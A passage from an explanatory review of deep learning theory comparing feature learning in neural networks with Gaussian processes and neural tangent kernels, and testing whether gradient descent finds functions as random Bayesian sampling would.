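Staircase functions keep the hidden structure of a parity but provide intermediate clues to it. Göring, London and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, used one with 30 inputs, again each +1 or −1. It is a sum of eight products, including z₇, z₂z₇, z₀z₂z₇ and a product of seven inputs. The terms can be ordered so that each adds exactly one new input.

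Because of the first term, input 7 predicts part of the output by itself, so gradient descent soon gives some units a large weight on it. In those units, the term z₂z₇ then makes input 2 useful, which makes input 0 useful. Each step is easy after the one before. Göring and colleagues cite a proof by Emmanuel Abbe and colleagues that a network with one hidden layer can learn such a function from a number of examples that grows only in proportion to the number of inputs, if the relevant part of the function stays the same. The network in the proof may have to be extremely wide.

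Multi-index functions are a continuous counterpart. Their output depends on the input only through its components along a few directions, or one direction for a single-index function. If the target is a polynomial of this kind, a network can first find the directions and then fit a polynomial in the components along them. In the proofs that Göring and colleagues collect, the number of examples the network needs grows as the square of the number of input variables, whatever the degree of the polynomial. The theorem again places a condition on the target, whose average curvature must reveal every relevant direction.

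The table shows how much smaller each problem becomes once a learner knows which inputs or directions matter. The staircase and multi-index rows use the sizes from Göring and colleagues' experiments.

| Target | What the learner must distinguish | Number using all inputs | Number using only the relevant ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of 4 out of 30 inputs | Four-input parities | 27,405 | 1 |
| Largest term of the staircase, with 8 relevant inputs out of 30 | Seven-input parities | 2,035,800 | 8 |
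| Degree-5 polynomial along 3 directions in 20 dimensions | Independent terms of degree 5 | 42,504 | 21 |

Göring and colleagues trained networks with four hidden layers of 400 ReLU units on both kinds of target and compared them with their neural tangent kernels. After about 1,000 examples, the networks' error fell orders of magnitude below the kernels'. With 20,000 examples and layers of 2,000 units, the test loss on the staircase was about 2 × 10⁻⁷, so the network had learned the function almost perfectly. By the same counting as for parity, a symmetric kernel given 20,000 examples can capture at most 1 per cent of the seven-input term, which supplies an eighth of the target's variance.

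The theory of kernels explains when to expect such gaps. A kernel learns patterns with large eigenvalues fastest and from the fewest examples. If most of the target lies in these patterns, the kernel does well without any change. Göring and colleagues found that the target aligned with these patterns much better for CIFAR-10 than for the staircase, and on CIFAR-10 the kernel performed about as well as the network until about 10,000 examples. The synthetic targets show that feature learning can be the main reason a network generalises. They do not show how often this is true of real tasks, because theorists designed them to have structure that a symmetric kernel cannot exploit.

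### An infinitely wide network that does learn features

Yang and Hu showed that whether a network learns features in the infinite-width limit depends on how one scales it as it widens. With one hidden layer of N units, the NTK limit divides the sum over units by √N, which is why each unit's response barely changes during training.

Suppose we divide the sum by N instead and multiply the learning rate by N. At the start, the random contributions of the units nearly cancel, so the output is close to zero. To bring it to 1, the units must change their responses by an amount of order 1, whatever the width. Their features therefore still change during training even as N goes to infinity. Yang and Hu's maximal update parametrisation extends this to deeper networks. In the family of scalings they studied, it is the only one that gives every layer's updates the largest possible effect without making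 the network's values grow indefinitely as N increases.

They also proved that, for every scaling in this family, if training remains stable and the output changes at all, the infinitely wide network either learns features or follows gradient descent with a fixed kernel, but never a mixture of the two. The proof covers fully connected networks with tanh units or a smooth approximation to ReLU, trained for a number of steps that does not grow with the width. The usual way of setting up a network leads to a fixed kernel, because the learning rate must be inversely proportional to the width to keep training stable. An ordinary network of finite width can still learn features, but this effect weakens as the network widens.

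The difference matters when a network learns one task in preparation for another. Suppose we train a network on the first task, then replace its output layer and train only the new one on the second task. In a kernel limit, the hidden layers still have the kernel they started with, so training on the first task has no effect on the second.

Yang and Hu tested this with Word2Vec, a method that learns a numerical representation of each word by predicting words from their neighbours. They then used the representations to solve analogies, such as finding the word that is to "queen" as "man" is to "woman". Each word has its own input, so before training all words are equally different from one another. A network whose features never change can therefore only guess among the 71,291 words of the smaller vocabulary. The table gives the percentage of analogies that each network solved after training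 on two collections of Wikipedia text.

| Text | Width 256 | Width 1,024 | Infinite width, features learned | Infinite width, kernel limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text8 | 41.58 | 42.56 | 43.31 | 0.0 |
| fil9 (larger) | 54.24 | 55.69 | 56.45 | 0.0 |

In a second test, networks were trained on many handwritten characters and then had to distinguish five new ones from one example of each. Guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. The kernel limits of a linear network reached 41.7 per cent accuracy, while a network of the same kind with only eight hidden units reached 64.5 per cent.

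Yang and Hu chose both tasks because they depend heavily on learned features, so the size of these gaps is not typical. They also had to use linear networks with one hidden layer, since finding the exact feature-learning limit takes a great deal of computation for most other networks. Still, the networks in these experiments improved as they widened, approaching the performance of the feature-learning limit.

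### A better bias, or only fewer units?

Chris Mingard of the Oxford group debated the purpose of feature learning with a commenter called interstice in an online discussion of the group's work. Mingard argued that features let a network of limited size express a function that would otherwise need many more units, and that they do not improve the network's inductive bias.

He asked readers to imagine a network only just wide enough to represent the target. If its hidden layers are frozen at random values, no choice of output weights will fit the data, so training has to adjust the hidden layers. In a wide enough network, training the output weights alone is sufficient, even with random hidden layers. On his account, practical networks have to learn features because they are thin. An ImageNet picture has about 200,000 input values, and the layers of a standard residual network are at least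 100 times narrower than that.

Mingard supported this with an argument about random sampling. He said that drawing whole networks at random until one fits the data gives the same distribution over functions as freezing random hidden layers and drawing only the output weights, provided we ignore hidden layers that cannot fit the data. If gradient descent behaves like random sampling, it too should gain nothing from features except the ability to fit the data.

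This needs a stronger condition than the one he gave. Suppose that random output weights fit the data once in 100 attempts with hidden layers A, and once in 10,000 attempts with hidden layers B. If we freeze the hidden layers first and then draw output weights until they fit, A and B are equally likely to appear in the final network. If we redraw the whole network at every attempt, A appears in 99 per cent of the successes, because this procedure favours hidden layers that make a fit more likely. In general, the two procedures agree only when a fit is equally likely with all hidden layers, as it is at infinite width.

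interstice doubted that different ways of fitting the data would share one inductive bias. We could widen the thin network and train only its last layer, redraw all its weights until they fit, or train it by gradient descent, and each method might prefer different functions. A trained network might, for instance, develop a single unit that detects cars. A Gaussian process would have to imitate that unit with a huge sum of random functions, chosen to agree with it on the training pictures, and this sum would probably be less reliable on new ones. interstice admitted that this was partly conjecture, and put more weight on Yang and Hu's result. Randomly sampled networks turn into Gaussian processes as they widen, while networks trained by gradient descent can continue to learn features, which suggests that the two work by different mechanisms.

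Another participant replied that practitioners did not use the scaling that gives Yang and Hu's limit, so the result did not show how existing networks learn. They also noted that one can condition a Gaussian process on a large dataset and use the posterior as the prior for a new dataset, which is a kind of transfer without feature learning. This works if both datasets concern the same output. But *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* points out that the outputs of an infinitely wide Bayesian network are independent of each other, and remain so after conditioning.

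Under the infinite-width prior, a network with separate outputs for cats and dogs learns nothing about dogs from labels for cats. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) treats this as a serious defect of the prior.

A theorem by Hron and colleagues settles one point in the exchange in interstice's favour. Mingard suggested that the hidden layers of an extremely wide, randomly sampled network might still change, because the Gaussian process describes only the network's output, not its layers. interstice expected a proof that the layers do not change, and later found a paper that derived this.

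Göring and colleagues, who include Mingard, have since tested whether features help only by letting a network express functions with fewer units. If so, a network's advantage over its kernel should disappear once the network is wide enough. They varied the width of networks trained with the maximal update parametrisation. Above a threshold, neither the test error nor the number of examples at which the networks began to outperform their kernels depended on width. The parity calculation also suggests that features have another benefit, since a kernel that can express every parity still needs tens of thousands of examples to learn one. On these targets, feature learning therefore improves the inductive bias.

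However, the experiments compare trained networks with kernels, not with randomly sampled networks of the same finite width. Mingard said he would accept his own conclusion only after a rigorous comparison with such randomly sampled networks. His broader claim, that gradient descent finds the same functions as random sampling, could still be true even if he was wrong about what features are for.

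### The amount of change is a poor guide

If networks generalise because they learn features, one might expect networks whose features change more to generalise better. Göring and colleagues tested several published measures of feature learning by training networks on true labels and on shuffled labels. Networks trained on shuffled labels can't learn anything that generalises, so a measure that tracks useful learning should give different values in the two cases.

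Most of the measures failed. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the neural tangent kernel changed by similar amounts with true and shuffled labels. On the staircase function, the change became larger for true labels at around 3,000 examples, but multiplying the network's output by 100 removed this difference while hardly changing the test error. A measure based on the last hidden layer gave similar results for both types of label, because a network that memorises noise can also concentrate its representation on a few directions.

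One variant did follow the test error closely. It measured how well the leading features of the last layer could reproduce the target function, not the function the network had learned. Calculating it requires knowing the target, so it cannot predict generalisation in practice. But it clarifies the claim that networks succeed by learning features. The new features must suit the target, and a large change in the hidden layers can be useless or even serve to memorise noise. A small change can be enough if the initial kernel already suits the task.

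### Bayesian networks that learn features

Feature learning counts against the infinitely wide Gaussian process as a complete model of networks, but it doesn't count against a Bayesian account. The hidden layers stay fixed in this limit only because the width goes to infinity while the number of examples stays finite. If both grow in proportion, the data can change the kernel of a Bayesian network.

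Helias and colleagues work this out for a linear network with one hidden layer and two classes labelled +1 and −1. Conditioning makes examples of the same class more alike under the kernel and examples of different classes less alike. With N hidden units, each entry of the kernel changes only by about 1/N. But the changes all follow the pattern of the labels, so with P examples their combined effect along that pattern is about P/N. In a simulation with 100 units and 80 examples, this ratio is 0.8, which is substantial. With a million units, it would be 0.00008, and the fixed kernel would be an excellent approximation.

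How much this helps depends on the architecture. Aiudi, Pacelli and colleagues (2023) studied Bayesian networks with one hidden layer in the same proportional limit in *Local Kernel Renormalization as a mechanism for feature learning*. They found that in a fully connected network, the data only multiply the whole kernel by a single number. Changing the prior variance of the output weights has the same effect, so an infinitely wide network with a well-chosen variance can predict just as well. This would explain why wide, fully connected networks often do no worse than narrower ones.

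A convolutional network applies the same small filters to different patches of a picture. If two pictures of 28 × 28 pixels are each divided into four square patches, there are 16 ways to pair a patch from the first with a patch from the second. With infinitely many filters, the kernel includes only the four pairs in matching positions and weights them equally. With finitely many filters, conditioning on the data can adjust the weight of every pair, so the network can give more influence to the parts of the picture that help to predict the label.

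The two calculations rest on different approximations. Aiudi and colleagues track only the overall scale of the kernel in the fully connected case, whereas the calculation with class labels allows every entry of the kernel to change. Aiudi and colleagues do not rule out other forms of feature learning in fully connected networks, and their derivation relies on an approximation that they justify only informally. In both calculations, Bayesian conditioning can nevertheless produce features that depend on the labels.

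Yang and Hu describe their feature-learning limit as "incompatible with any Bayesian perspective", because every random start leads to the same trained function, leaving no spread of functions to compare with a posterior. This result concerns gradient descent in that limit and doesn't rule out feature learning in a Bayesian network with similar scaling. Helias and colleagues cite work that extends the theory of adaptive Bayesian kernels to Yang and Hu's scaling of the output weights. Gradient descent may not learn the same features, though, and Aiudi and colleagues caution that practical optimisers may learn features in ways that Bayesian sampling does not.

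## How closely Gaussian processes match networks on real data

The argument for a common explanation assumes that networks and Gaussian processes both generalise well. Both do far better than chance on natural data, but a shared cause can't explain a difference in their performance, so the size of that difference matters. Göring and colleagues measure it by training a network and its tangent kernel on the same examples and subtracting the network's test error from the kernel's. They call the result the feature learning gap, which presupposes that feature learning explains the difference. In some comparisons the gap is negative, meaning that the kernel predicts better.

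### Matched comparisons from 2017 to 2023

The earliest comparisons for deep networks used fully connected layers. In 2017, Lee, Bahri and colleagues tuned networks and NNGPs separately on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and compared the best of each. *Harnessing the Power of Infinitely Wide Deep Nets on Small-data Tasks* (Arora, Salakhutdinov and colleagues, 2019) compared networks with the NTK on 90 small datasets from the UCI collection, a standard test bed for classifiers.

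Convolutional kernels take far more computation. Novak, Xiao and colleagues derived the NNGP of a convolutional network in *Bayesian Deep Convolutional Networks with Many Channels are Gaussian Processes* (2018). Arora, Du and colleagues gave a practical way to compute the convolutional NTK exactly in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (2019). Adlam, Lee and colleagues spread such calculations over many machines in *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples* (2023).

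The table gives test accuracies. These are historical results, which show how matched pairs compare and not how accurate the best current classifiers are.

| Year | Data | Architecture | Network | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | MNIST | Fully connected | 98.6% | 98.8% (NNGP) |
| 2017 | CIFAR-10 | Fully connected | 53.1% | 55.7% (NNGP) |
| 2018 | CIFAR-10 | Convolutional, with pooling | 85.2% | 77.4% (NNGP, added in 2020) |
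| 2019 | CIFAR-10 | Convolutional, no pooling, best depth for each | 75.6% | 66.0% (NTK) |
| 2019 | CIFAR-10 | Convolutional, with pooling, best depth for each | 83.8% | 77.4% (NTK) |
| 2019 | 90 small UCI datasets, average | Fully connected | 81.0% | 82.0% (NTK) |
| 2023 | CIFAR-10 with altered copies of the pictures | Ten-layer convolutional ("Myrtle") | 96.0% | 91.2% |

Convolutional networks beat their kernels by about 5 to 10 percentage points, while fully connected networks do slightly worse than theirs. The network and kernel in the last row are less closely matched than those in the other rows, because the network's figure comes from an earlier study.

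### Noise from the random start

The NTK's mean prediction has an advantage over a trained wide network because it leaves out the random initial function that the network keeps. Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020) measured this advantage on CIFAR-10 in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*. Fully connected networks trained with a small learning rate and no regularisation reached 46.2 per cent accuracy, against 58.3 per cent for the NTK. Subtracting each network's initial function raised its accuracy to 51.7 per cent. Averaging 64 networks from different random starts raised accuracy to about 58 per cent, so nearly all of the network's deficit was noise from the random start.

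Arora, Salakhutdinov and colleagues suspect the same cause on the UCI datasets. They also found that the network's accuracy was within 5 points of the NTK's on every dataset, whereas a random forest's could differ from either by as much as 20. This is some evidence that the network and the NTK are more closely related than two flexible methods need be, although similar accuracy doesn't show that they make the same mistakes.

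### Pooling and shared filters

A convolutional layer shares its filters across a picture, so its responses to an object move when the object moves. Novak and colleagues proved that, without pooling, this sharing makes no difference to the Gaussian process, although many researchers regard it as a main strength of convolutional networks. The infinite-width kernel compares only matching positions, so it is exactly the same if each position has its own filters.

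Average pooling averages each filter's responses over all positions before the output layer. The kernel then compares every position in one picture with every position in the other, so it treats a picture and a shifted copy as similar. This changes the prior, and it helped both methods by a similar amount in Arora, Du and colleagues' experiments. Pooling raised the accuracy of an 11-layer kernel from 65.9 to 77.4 per cent, and that of the matching network from 69.5 to 82.9 per cent.

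Networks without pooling can still benefit from shared filters, but apparently only when training takes them away from the kernel limit. Novak and colleagues found that these networks did worse than the corresponding Gaussian process when trained to a perfect fit at a small learning rate, but better than it when they used ReLU units and a large learning rate. Networks with separate filters at each position showed no such improvement. Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues found that when pictures were shifted, wide networks without pooling lost accuracy as fast as a fully connected network did. A narrower network trained with weight decay lost accuracy much more slowly.

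Depth also helped these networks more than it helped their kernels. Without pooling, the accuracy of Arora, Du and colleagues' networks rose from 60.0 per cent with three layers to 75.6 per cent with 21, while that of the kernels stayed between 64 and 66 per cent.

### Training methods that break the correspondence

A large learning rate or weight decay can move the weights so far that the network no longer matches the NTK. Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues compared plain training with training that combined a large learning rate, weight decay, early stopping and data augmentation, which adds shifted and mirrored copies of the training images.

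| Architecture (CIFAR-10) | Network, plain training | Network, all four methods | NTK | NNGP | NNGP with augmentation and whitening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 46.2% | 69.4% | 58.3% | 58.6% | 62.4% |
| Convolutional, no pooling | 60.7% | 85.6% | 66.8% | 66.7% | 73.2% |
| Convolutional, with pooling | 80.6% | 86.7% | 77.0% | 78.0% | 84.8% |

With plain training, the kernels are more accurate than the networks for two of the three architectures, but with all four methods the networks are more accurate for all three. The most striking improvement is in the convolutional network without pooling, where weight decay and early stopping together raised accuracy from 60.7 to 75.9 per cent without augmentation. Early stopping alone can't easily explain this, because in kernel regression it has much the same effect as the noise term σ² in the Gaussian process formula, and Lee, Schoenholz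 and colleagues had already tuned that term for the kernels without augmentation.

Some of the gap, however, has little to do with learned features. Whitening is a fixed change to the inputs that rescales the pictures so that the strongest patterns of variation in the pixels, such as overall brightness, do not dominate. A mild form of it raised the accuracy of the NTK with pooling from 77.0 to 83.2 per cent and that of the plainly trained network from 80.6 to 83.8, which narrowed the gap between them from 3.6 points to 0.6.

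The NNGP usually did at least as well as the NTK on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Fashion-MNIST. So at infinite width, replacing Bayesian conditioning with gradient descent on all the layers does not generally improve accuracy. This fits Skalse's claim that gradient descent contributes little to the inductive bias, but only in the limit where the network cannot learn features.

### What happens as the data grow

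A kernel can beat a strong network when both are trained on very few images. Arora, Salakhutdinov and colleagues trained a 14-layer convolutional NTK and ResNet-34, a standard residual network, on small samples from CIFAR-10. With 320 images, the kernel reached 36.6 per cent accuracy and the network 33.2. With 1,280, they were about level, at 48.9 per cent for the kernel and 49.1 for the network.

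That comparison mixes two architectures. When Göring and colleagues compared a wide residual network with its own tangent kernel, the network was more accurate only with more than about 10,000 training examples. In Lee, Bahri and colleagues' tests of fully connected ReLU networks, the Gaussian process remained more accurate than the network, by 3.8 percentage points with 1,000 training images, 2.3 with 10,000 and 2.5 with 45,000.

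Data augmentation complicates such comparisons because it takes much more computation for kernels than for networks. A network can train on a newly altered version of each picture on every pass through the data, but a kernel must treat every altered copy as another training example. Adlam and colleagues expanded CIFAR-10 twentyfold, to a million pictures. The kernel without pooling then reached 81.3 per cent, compared with 73.2 for the less computationally demanding method in the table above, which averages the predictions of many kernels fitted to separately altered copies of the data. It was still 4.3 points behind the network trained with all four methods. The gap was 5.3 points for fully connected networks and 4.8 for the Myrtle network.

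Between the 2019 and 2023 comparisons, the gap narrowed in accuracy but widened in relative error. In Arora, Du and colleagues' 2019 study, the best convolutional network was 6.3 percentage points more accurate than its kernel, a larger lead than the Myrtle network had in 2023. But the 2019 kernel made 1.4 times as many errors as its network, and the 2023 kernel made 2.2 times as many.

To study larger datasets, Adlam and colleagues used CIFAR-5m, a set of artificial pictures made by a generative model trained on CIFAR-10. Beyond the smallest samples, the kernels' error fell as a power of the number of examples and was still falling at the largest sizes. With 1.6 million pictures, the Myrtle kernel classified 89.5 per cent of new artificial pictures correctly, against 89.4 per cent for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-5m. But the two models have different architectures, and flaws in the artificial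 pictures may limit the accuracy of both.

The gap is also small or absent on some other kinds of data. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 training pictures in 200 classes, a kernel reached 44.7 per cent accuracy without augmentation, between two modern networks at 43.1 and 45.4. Adlam and colleagues' kernel beat the best reported method on three of six tests of predicting how mutations affect a viral protein, and lost on the other three. On a benchmark of molecules, its average precision was 0.265, above two basic graph networks (0.202 and 0.227) but below the best network (0.301).

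### The cost of exact Gaussian processes

Fitting an exact Gaussian process requires computing a kernel value for every pair of the n training examples and then solving n linear equations. Memory grows as n², and the time for the standard solution grows as n³. Going from 50,000 to 5 million examples multiplies the memory by 10,000 and the time by a million. Adlam and colleagues used an iterative method that starts from a rough solution and improves it in steps, each taking time proportional to n². Storing the kernel for 5 million examples still took about 100 terabytes. On 1.6 million examples, they also tried four approximations to the equations that need less computation, but all were less accurate.

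With pooling, most of the computation goes into the kernel values. A CIFAR-10 picture has 1,024 pixels, so each pair of pictures involves about a million pairs of positions. Adlam and colleagues put the time to compute the whole Myrtle kernel for CIFAR-10 at about 300 hours on a graphics processor (GPU), compared with less than a minute for an RBF kernel. ImageNet pictures at the usual resolution have 49 times as many pixels, so each pair takes about 2,400 times as long, and there are about 25 times as many pictures. At the same rate, the kernel would take several hundred million GPU-hours.

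The comparison is much less feasible for large language models. If each word or word fragment in the training text counts as an example, a trillion examples would need a kernel matrix of about 4 trillion terabytes. *Infinite attention* (2020) derives kernels for attention layers, a central component of language models, but its test on text used only 25,000 training examples, in a task of classifying IMDb film reviews as positive or negative. The inputs were word vectors that another method had already learned from a large body of text.

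Transfer between tasks is also largely untested on natural data, since a fixed kernel retains no features from an earlier task. Arora, Salakhutdinov and colleagues used a convolutional NTK to classify pictures from a few examples, and it consistently beat the usual linear classifier. But both classifiers worked on features from a network trained on ImageNet, so the transfer depended on what that network had learned.

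### Kernels that learn from the labels

A deep kernel machine keeps much of the mathematics of Gaussian processes but lets the data change the kernel. Each layer has a matrix of similarities between examples in place of hidden units, and training adjusts this matrix. The objective favours matrices that make the labels probable, and penalises departures from what a fixed kernel would compute from the layer below. If the penalty is strong enough, the result is an ordinary NNGP. To limit computation, the method learns a small set of artificial examples to stand in for the full training set.

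Milsom, Anson and Aitchison reached 94.5 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 in this way in *Stochastic Kernel Regularisation Improves Generalisation in Deep Kernel Machines* (2024). The best fixed kernel they cite reached 91.2 per cent, and standard residual networks reach around 95. An earlier version of their method had reached 92.7. They improved it by adding random noise to the similarity matrices during training, which reduces overfitting, and by using faster arithmetic, which allowed longer training.

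The method also differs from the fixed kernel in architecture and training, so learned similarities may not account for the whole 3.3-point improvement. But it has no conventional hidden units, and it came within about half a point of residual networks once it could learn a representation. Milsom and colleagues derive their objective from an approximation to Bayesian inference, so the result suggests that a broadly Bayesian method can close much of the gap between a fixed kernel and a network.

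### Which predictions have held

On Wilson's view, an ordinary flexible kernel with a reasonable preference for simplicity should do well. Adlam and colleagues report that an RBF kernel has an error of about 40 per cent on CIFAR-10, 50 points better than chance. Wilson's view makes no definite prediction about the size of the gap or how it changes with more data.

The Oxford group argues that the prior explains most of the success of neural networks. If so, a kernel that copies a network's architecture should have most of the network's advantage over simpler methods. This holds on CIFAR-10, where moving from the RBF kernel to the Myrtle kernel adds about 30 points without any feature learning, and moving to the Myrtle network adds only about 5 more. The group's view allows for a gap between kernel and network but gives no particular reason for the gap to grow with the amount of data.

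The feature-learning view does give a reason, which is that a network needs enough examples to learn which features are useful, whereas a fixed kernel never changes its measure of similarity. The convolutional results on CIFAR-10 agree with this prediction, but the plain fully connected results do not. Kernels are still improving on natural images, whereas they might have stopped if their fixed similarities were badly wrong for the task.

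Modest differences at this scale could become large at the scale of language models. Suppose a kernel's error falls as n^(−0.3) and a network's as n^(−0.35), where n is the number of training examples, and the two errors are equal at 10,000 examples. At a trillion examples, the kernel would make about 2.5 times as many errors as the network. If the network's exponent were −0.5 instead, the kernel would make about 40 times as many.

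## Does gradient descent choose functions as random sampling would?

Comparing a network with its kernel doesn't isolate the effect of training, because the kernel replaces the finite network as well. Guess-and-check keeps the network but, instead of using gradient descent, draws the parameters at random until a draw fits the training data. It should generalise almost as well as ordinary training if the architecture supplies most of the bias, and much worse if the optimiser does.

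### How an optimiser could supply the bias

Many researchers credit the optimiser for generalisation, and one of their arguments concerns the shape of the training error around a solution. Some parameter settings with zero training error lie in wide, flat regions, where small changes to the weights hardly affect the error, and others lie in narrow valleys. In *Entropy-SGD* (2016), Chaudhari, Choromanska and colleagues designed an optimiser that seeks flat regions because they expected networks there to generalise better. *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (2017) gives a reason, also used by Wilson, which is that weights in a flat region need only a coarse description.

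Flatness can be misleading, though, because the same function can look flat or sharp depending on how its weights are scaled. Suppose a ReLU unit's incoming and outgoing weights are both 1. Multiplying the incoming weight by 10 and dividing the outgoing weight by 10 leaves the function unchanged, but a change of 0.01 in the outgoing weight now alters the output ten times as much. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) acknowledges such counterexamples but judges the link between flatness and generalisation to be fairly robust.

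Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates each step from a small random batch of examples, and the resulting noise might move the weights out of narrow valleys. According to *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), under simplifying assumptions this noise acts like a temperature proportional to η/(nB), where η is the learning rate, n the number of training examples and B the batch size. Larger batches should therefore weaken the effect, and raising the learning rate in proportion should restore it.

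Gradient descent can also favour small weights. Suppose a linear model has two weights and one training example, which it fits exactly when w₁ + 2w₂ = 5. Every step moves the weights along the direction (1, 2), so training from (0, 0) ends at (1, 2), the exact solution with the smallest norm. Despite this bias, gradient descent is equivalent to random sampling in this model if training starts from random Gaussian weights. Each run then ends at the exact solution nearest its starting point, and these endpoints have exactly the same distribution as Gaussian weights conditioned on fitting the example.

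The equivalence fails for classification. Guess-and-check accepts any classifier that puts every training example on the correct side of its boundary, but training on the logistic loss continues to push the boundary away from the examples after that. Daniel Soudry and colleagues proved that, for a linear classifier, the boundary approaches the one with the largest margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest example.

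A classifier in the plane shows why this can help. Its boundary is a straight line through the origin. Suppose the training data leave a 90-degree range of possible directions for the line, and guess-and-check picks any direction in that range with equal probability. If all inputs have the same length, the line with the largest margin is in the middle of the range. If the true direction is also equally likely to be anywhere in the range, it is on average 22.5 degrees from the middle but 30 degrees from a random pick. The expected error on new inputs in random directions is then 12.5 per cent for the largest-margin classifier and 16.7 per cent for guess-and-check. An optimiser can therefore outperform a random draw even when the prior is exactly right.

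### Counting the functions that training finds

To measure how much the optimiser changes, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared two probabilities for each function f that fits a training set S. P_SGD(f|S) is the probability that training from a random start ends at f. P_B(f|S) is the posterior probability of f, which is also the probability that guess-and-check would return it. Their main experiment went as follows:

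1. They divided the MNIST digits into even and odd, and took 10,000 for training and 100 for testing.
2. They defined a function by the labels it gives to the 100 test digits. This leaves 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, functions that fit the training set.
3. They trained a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units, stopped after the first pass through the data with no training errors, and recorded the 100 labels. They repeated this a million times from new random starts. The share of runs that gave a particular list of labels is the estimate of P_SGD for that function.
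4. They drew a million functions from the posterior of the matching NNGP, converted the outputs into labels and counted them in the same way to estimate P_B.

Estimating these probabilities does not use the test digits' correct labels. The digits are used only to sort an unlimited variety of functions into groups that can be counted.

The 913 functions that appeared in both samples accounted for 97.70 per cent of the probability under SGD and 99.96 per cent under the Gaussian process. The same few tens of functions made up 90 per cent of the probability in each case. For these, P_SGD and P_B typically differed by less than a factor of ten, although the average probability of a function that fits the training set is about 10⁻³⁰. The mean test error was 1.88 per cent for SGD and 1.61 per cent for the Gaussian process. Only about one in 10²⁵ of the functions that fit the training set make three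 or fewer errors on the 100 test digits.

The agreement extended to other optimisers, including Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight. It also held, though less closely in some cases, for convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST, a recurrent network on film reviews and a small network on radar measurements of the ionosphere. Mingard and colleagues trained between 10,000 and a million networks for each estimate. Valle Pérez and colleagues had earlier found a similar match for two variants of SGD on their small network with seven binary inputs.

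When Mingard and colleagues added a pooling step to the convolutional network, the probability of its most accurate function rose under both the Gaussian process and Adam. We would expect this if the architecture determines which functions training finds.

The comparison with the NTK is more surprising, since that kernel describes gradient descent in very wide networks. Functions found with the NTK accounted for only 65.8 per cent of the probability under SGD. The trained networks were closer to the NNGP, which involves no gradient descent. Mingard and colleagues suggest that this may be because the NTK assumes an infinitely small learning rate.

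### Why training might follow volume

Gradient descent follows a path, so it may not reach functions in proportion to their volume in parameter space. Mingard and colleagues offer an informal explanation based on basins of attraction. A function's basin is the set of starting points from which training leads to it. If volumes differ by many orders of magnitude, a function with an enormous volume will probably also have a large basin, even if other details change the basin's size by a factor of ten. They compare this with evolution, where a search often reaches the most common structures first.

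If the argument is right, the match should weaken when volumes are more even, and it does. Random labels make the posterior less concentrated. With 20 per cent of the training labels randomised, the functions found by both methods still accounted for 99.3 per cent of the Gaussian process's probability but only 24.3 per cent of the trained networks'. The test error was 5.8 per cent for the Gaussian process and 13.4 per cent for the networks. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 20,000 clean examples made the match closer.

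Another difference is that training stops soon after it enters the region of parameters that fit the data, while random sampling can land anywhere in that region. This may matter less than it seems, because most of the volume of a high-dimensional region lies near its boundary. In a ball with 1,000 dimensions, more than 99.99 per cent of the volume is in the outermost 1 per cent of the radius. The match between the two methods was similar when training with the optimiser Adagrad continued for 64 passes after reaching zero error.

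The choice of starting distribution matters more. Skalse points out that a network whose weights all start at zero would certainly not behave like a random sample.

### What batch size and optimiser change

Mingard and colleagues call the remaining differences second-order effects. The table gives the mean test error of the fully connected network on MNIST when they trained it with Adam and cross-entropy loss.

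| Batch size | Learning rate | Mean test error |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | Standard | 1.13% |
| 128 | Standard | 2.20% |
| 512 | Standard | 2.67% |
| 512 | Four times higher | 2.14% |

Networks trained with a batch size of 512 and four times the learning rate have the same ratio of learning rate to batch size, η/B, as those trained with a batch size of 128, and nearly the same error. This fits the theory that batch noise acts as a temperature, although that theory concerns plain SGD. With squared-error loss, however, larger batches generalised better, so noise does not always help.

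Different optimisers also gave slightly different distributions over functions. Adam resembled Adagrad, and RMSprop resembled Adadelta. How much these effects matter depends on the comparison. An increase in error from 1.13 to 2.67 per cent is tiny compared with the 50 per cent error of random guessing, but it more than doubles the number of mistakes.

### What the agreement can and cannot establish

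Mingard and colleagues estimated P_B from an infinitely wide network rather than by randomly sampling the network they trained. For the cross-entropy loss, they also used expectation propagation, which approximates an intractable posterior with a Gaussian. The points in the cross-entropy plots scatter more widely around the line of equality.

The tasks also had only two classes and at most 100 test examples. Doubling the test set roughly squares the number of samples needed. Even a million runs can be expected to find only functions with a probability of about one in a million or more. The vast number of bad functions have far smaller posterior probabilities, so the claim that SGD finds them as rarely as those probabilities imply is an extrapolation.

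John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, raised the scatter as an objection in an online discussion of the work. Many plots showed large departures from equality, and he saw no statistical measure of fit. He argued that the correlation was strong enough to establish a bias in the architecture but did not rule out a bias in SGD as well. Ruling that out would require showing that little bias remained after accounting for P_B.

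After hearing from Mingard and reading the full paper, Wentworth accepted that the vast majority of the bias comes from the prior. He relied on a rough estimate from the plots, which he thought too imprecise to rule out a small contribution from SGD. The published figures support such an estimate. The average function that fits has probability 10⁻³⁰, while a function that turns up in a million draws has a probability of roughly 10⁻⁶ or more. The prior therefore makes such a function at least 24 orders of magnitude more probable than the average, while SGD typically changes its probability by less than one order of magnitude.

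This way of counting makes the prior look better than it is, because most of those orders of magnitude come from rejecting labellings that any competent classifier would reject. Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different test images are nearly independent. If errors were fully independent, with a 0.1 per cent chance of error on each of 95 easy digits and a 30 per cent chance on each of five hard ones, the expected error would be 1.6 per cent, and the 32 functions that differ only on the hard digits would hold 91 per cent of the probability. These figures are close to the experimental ones.

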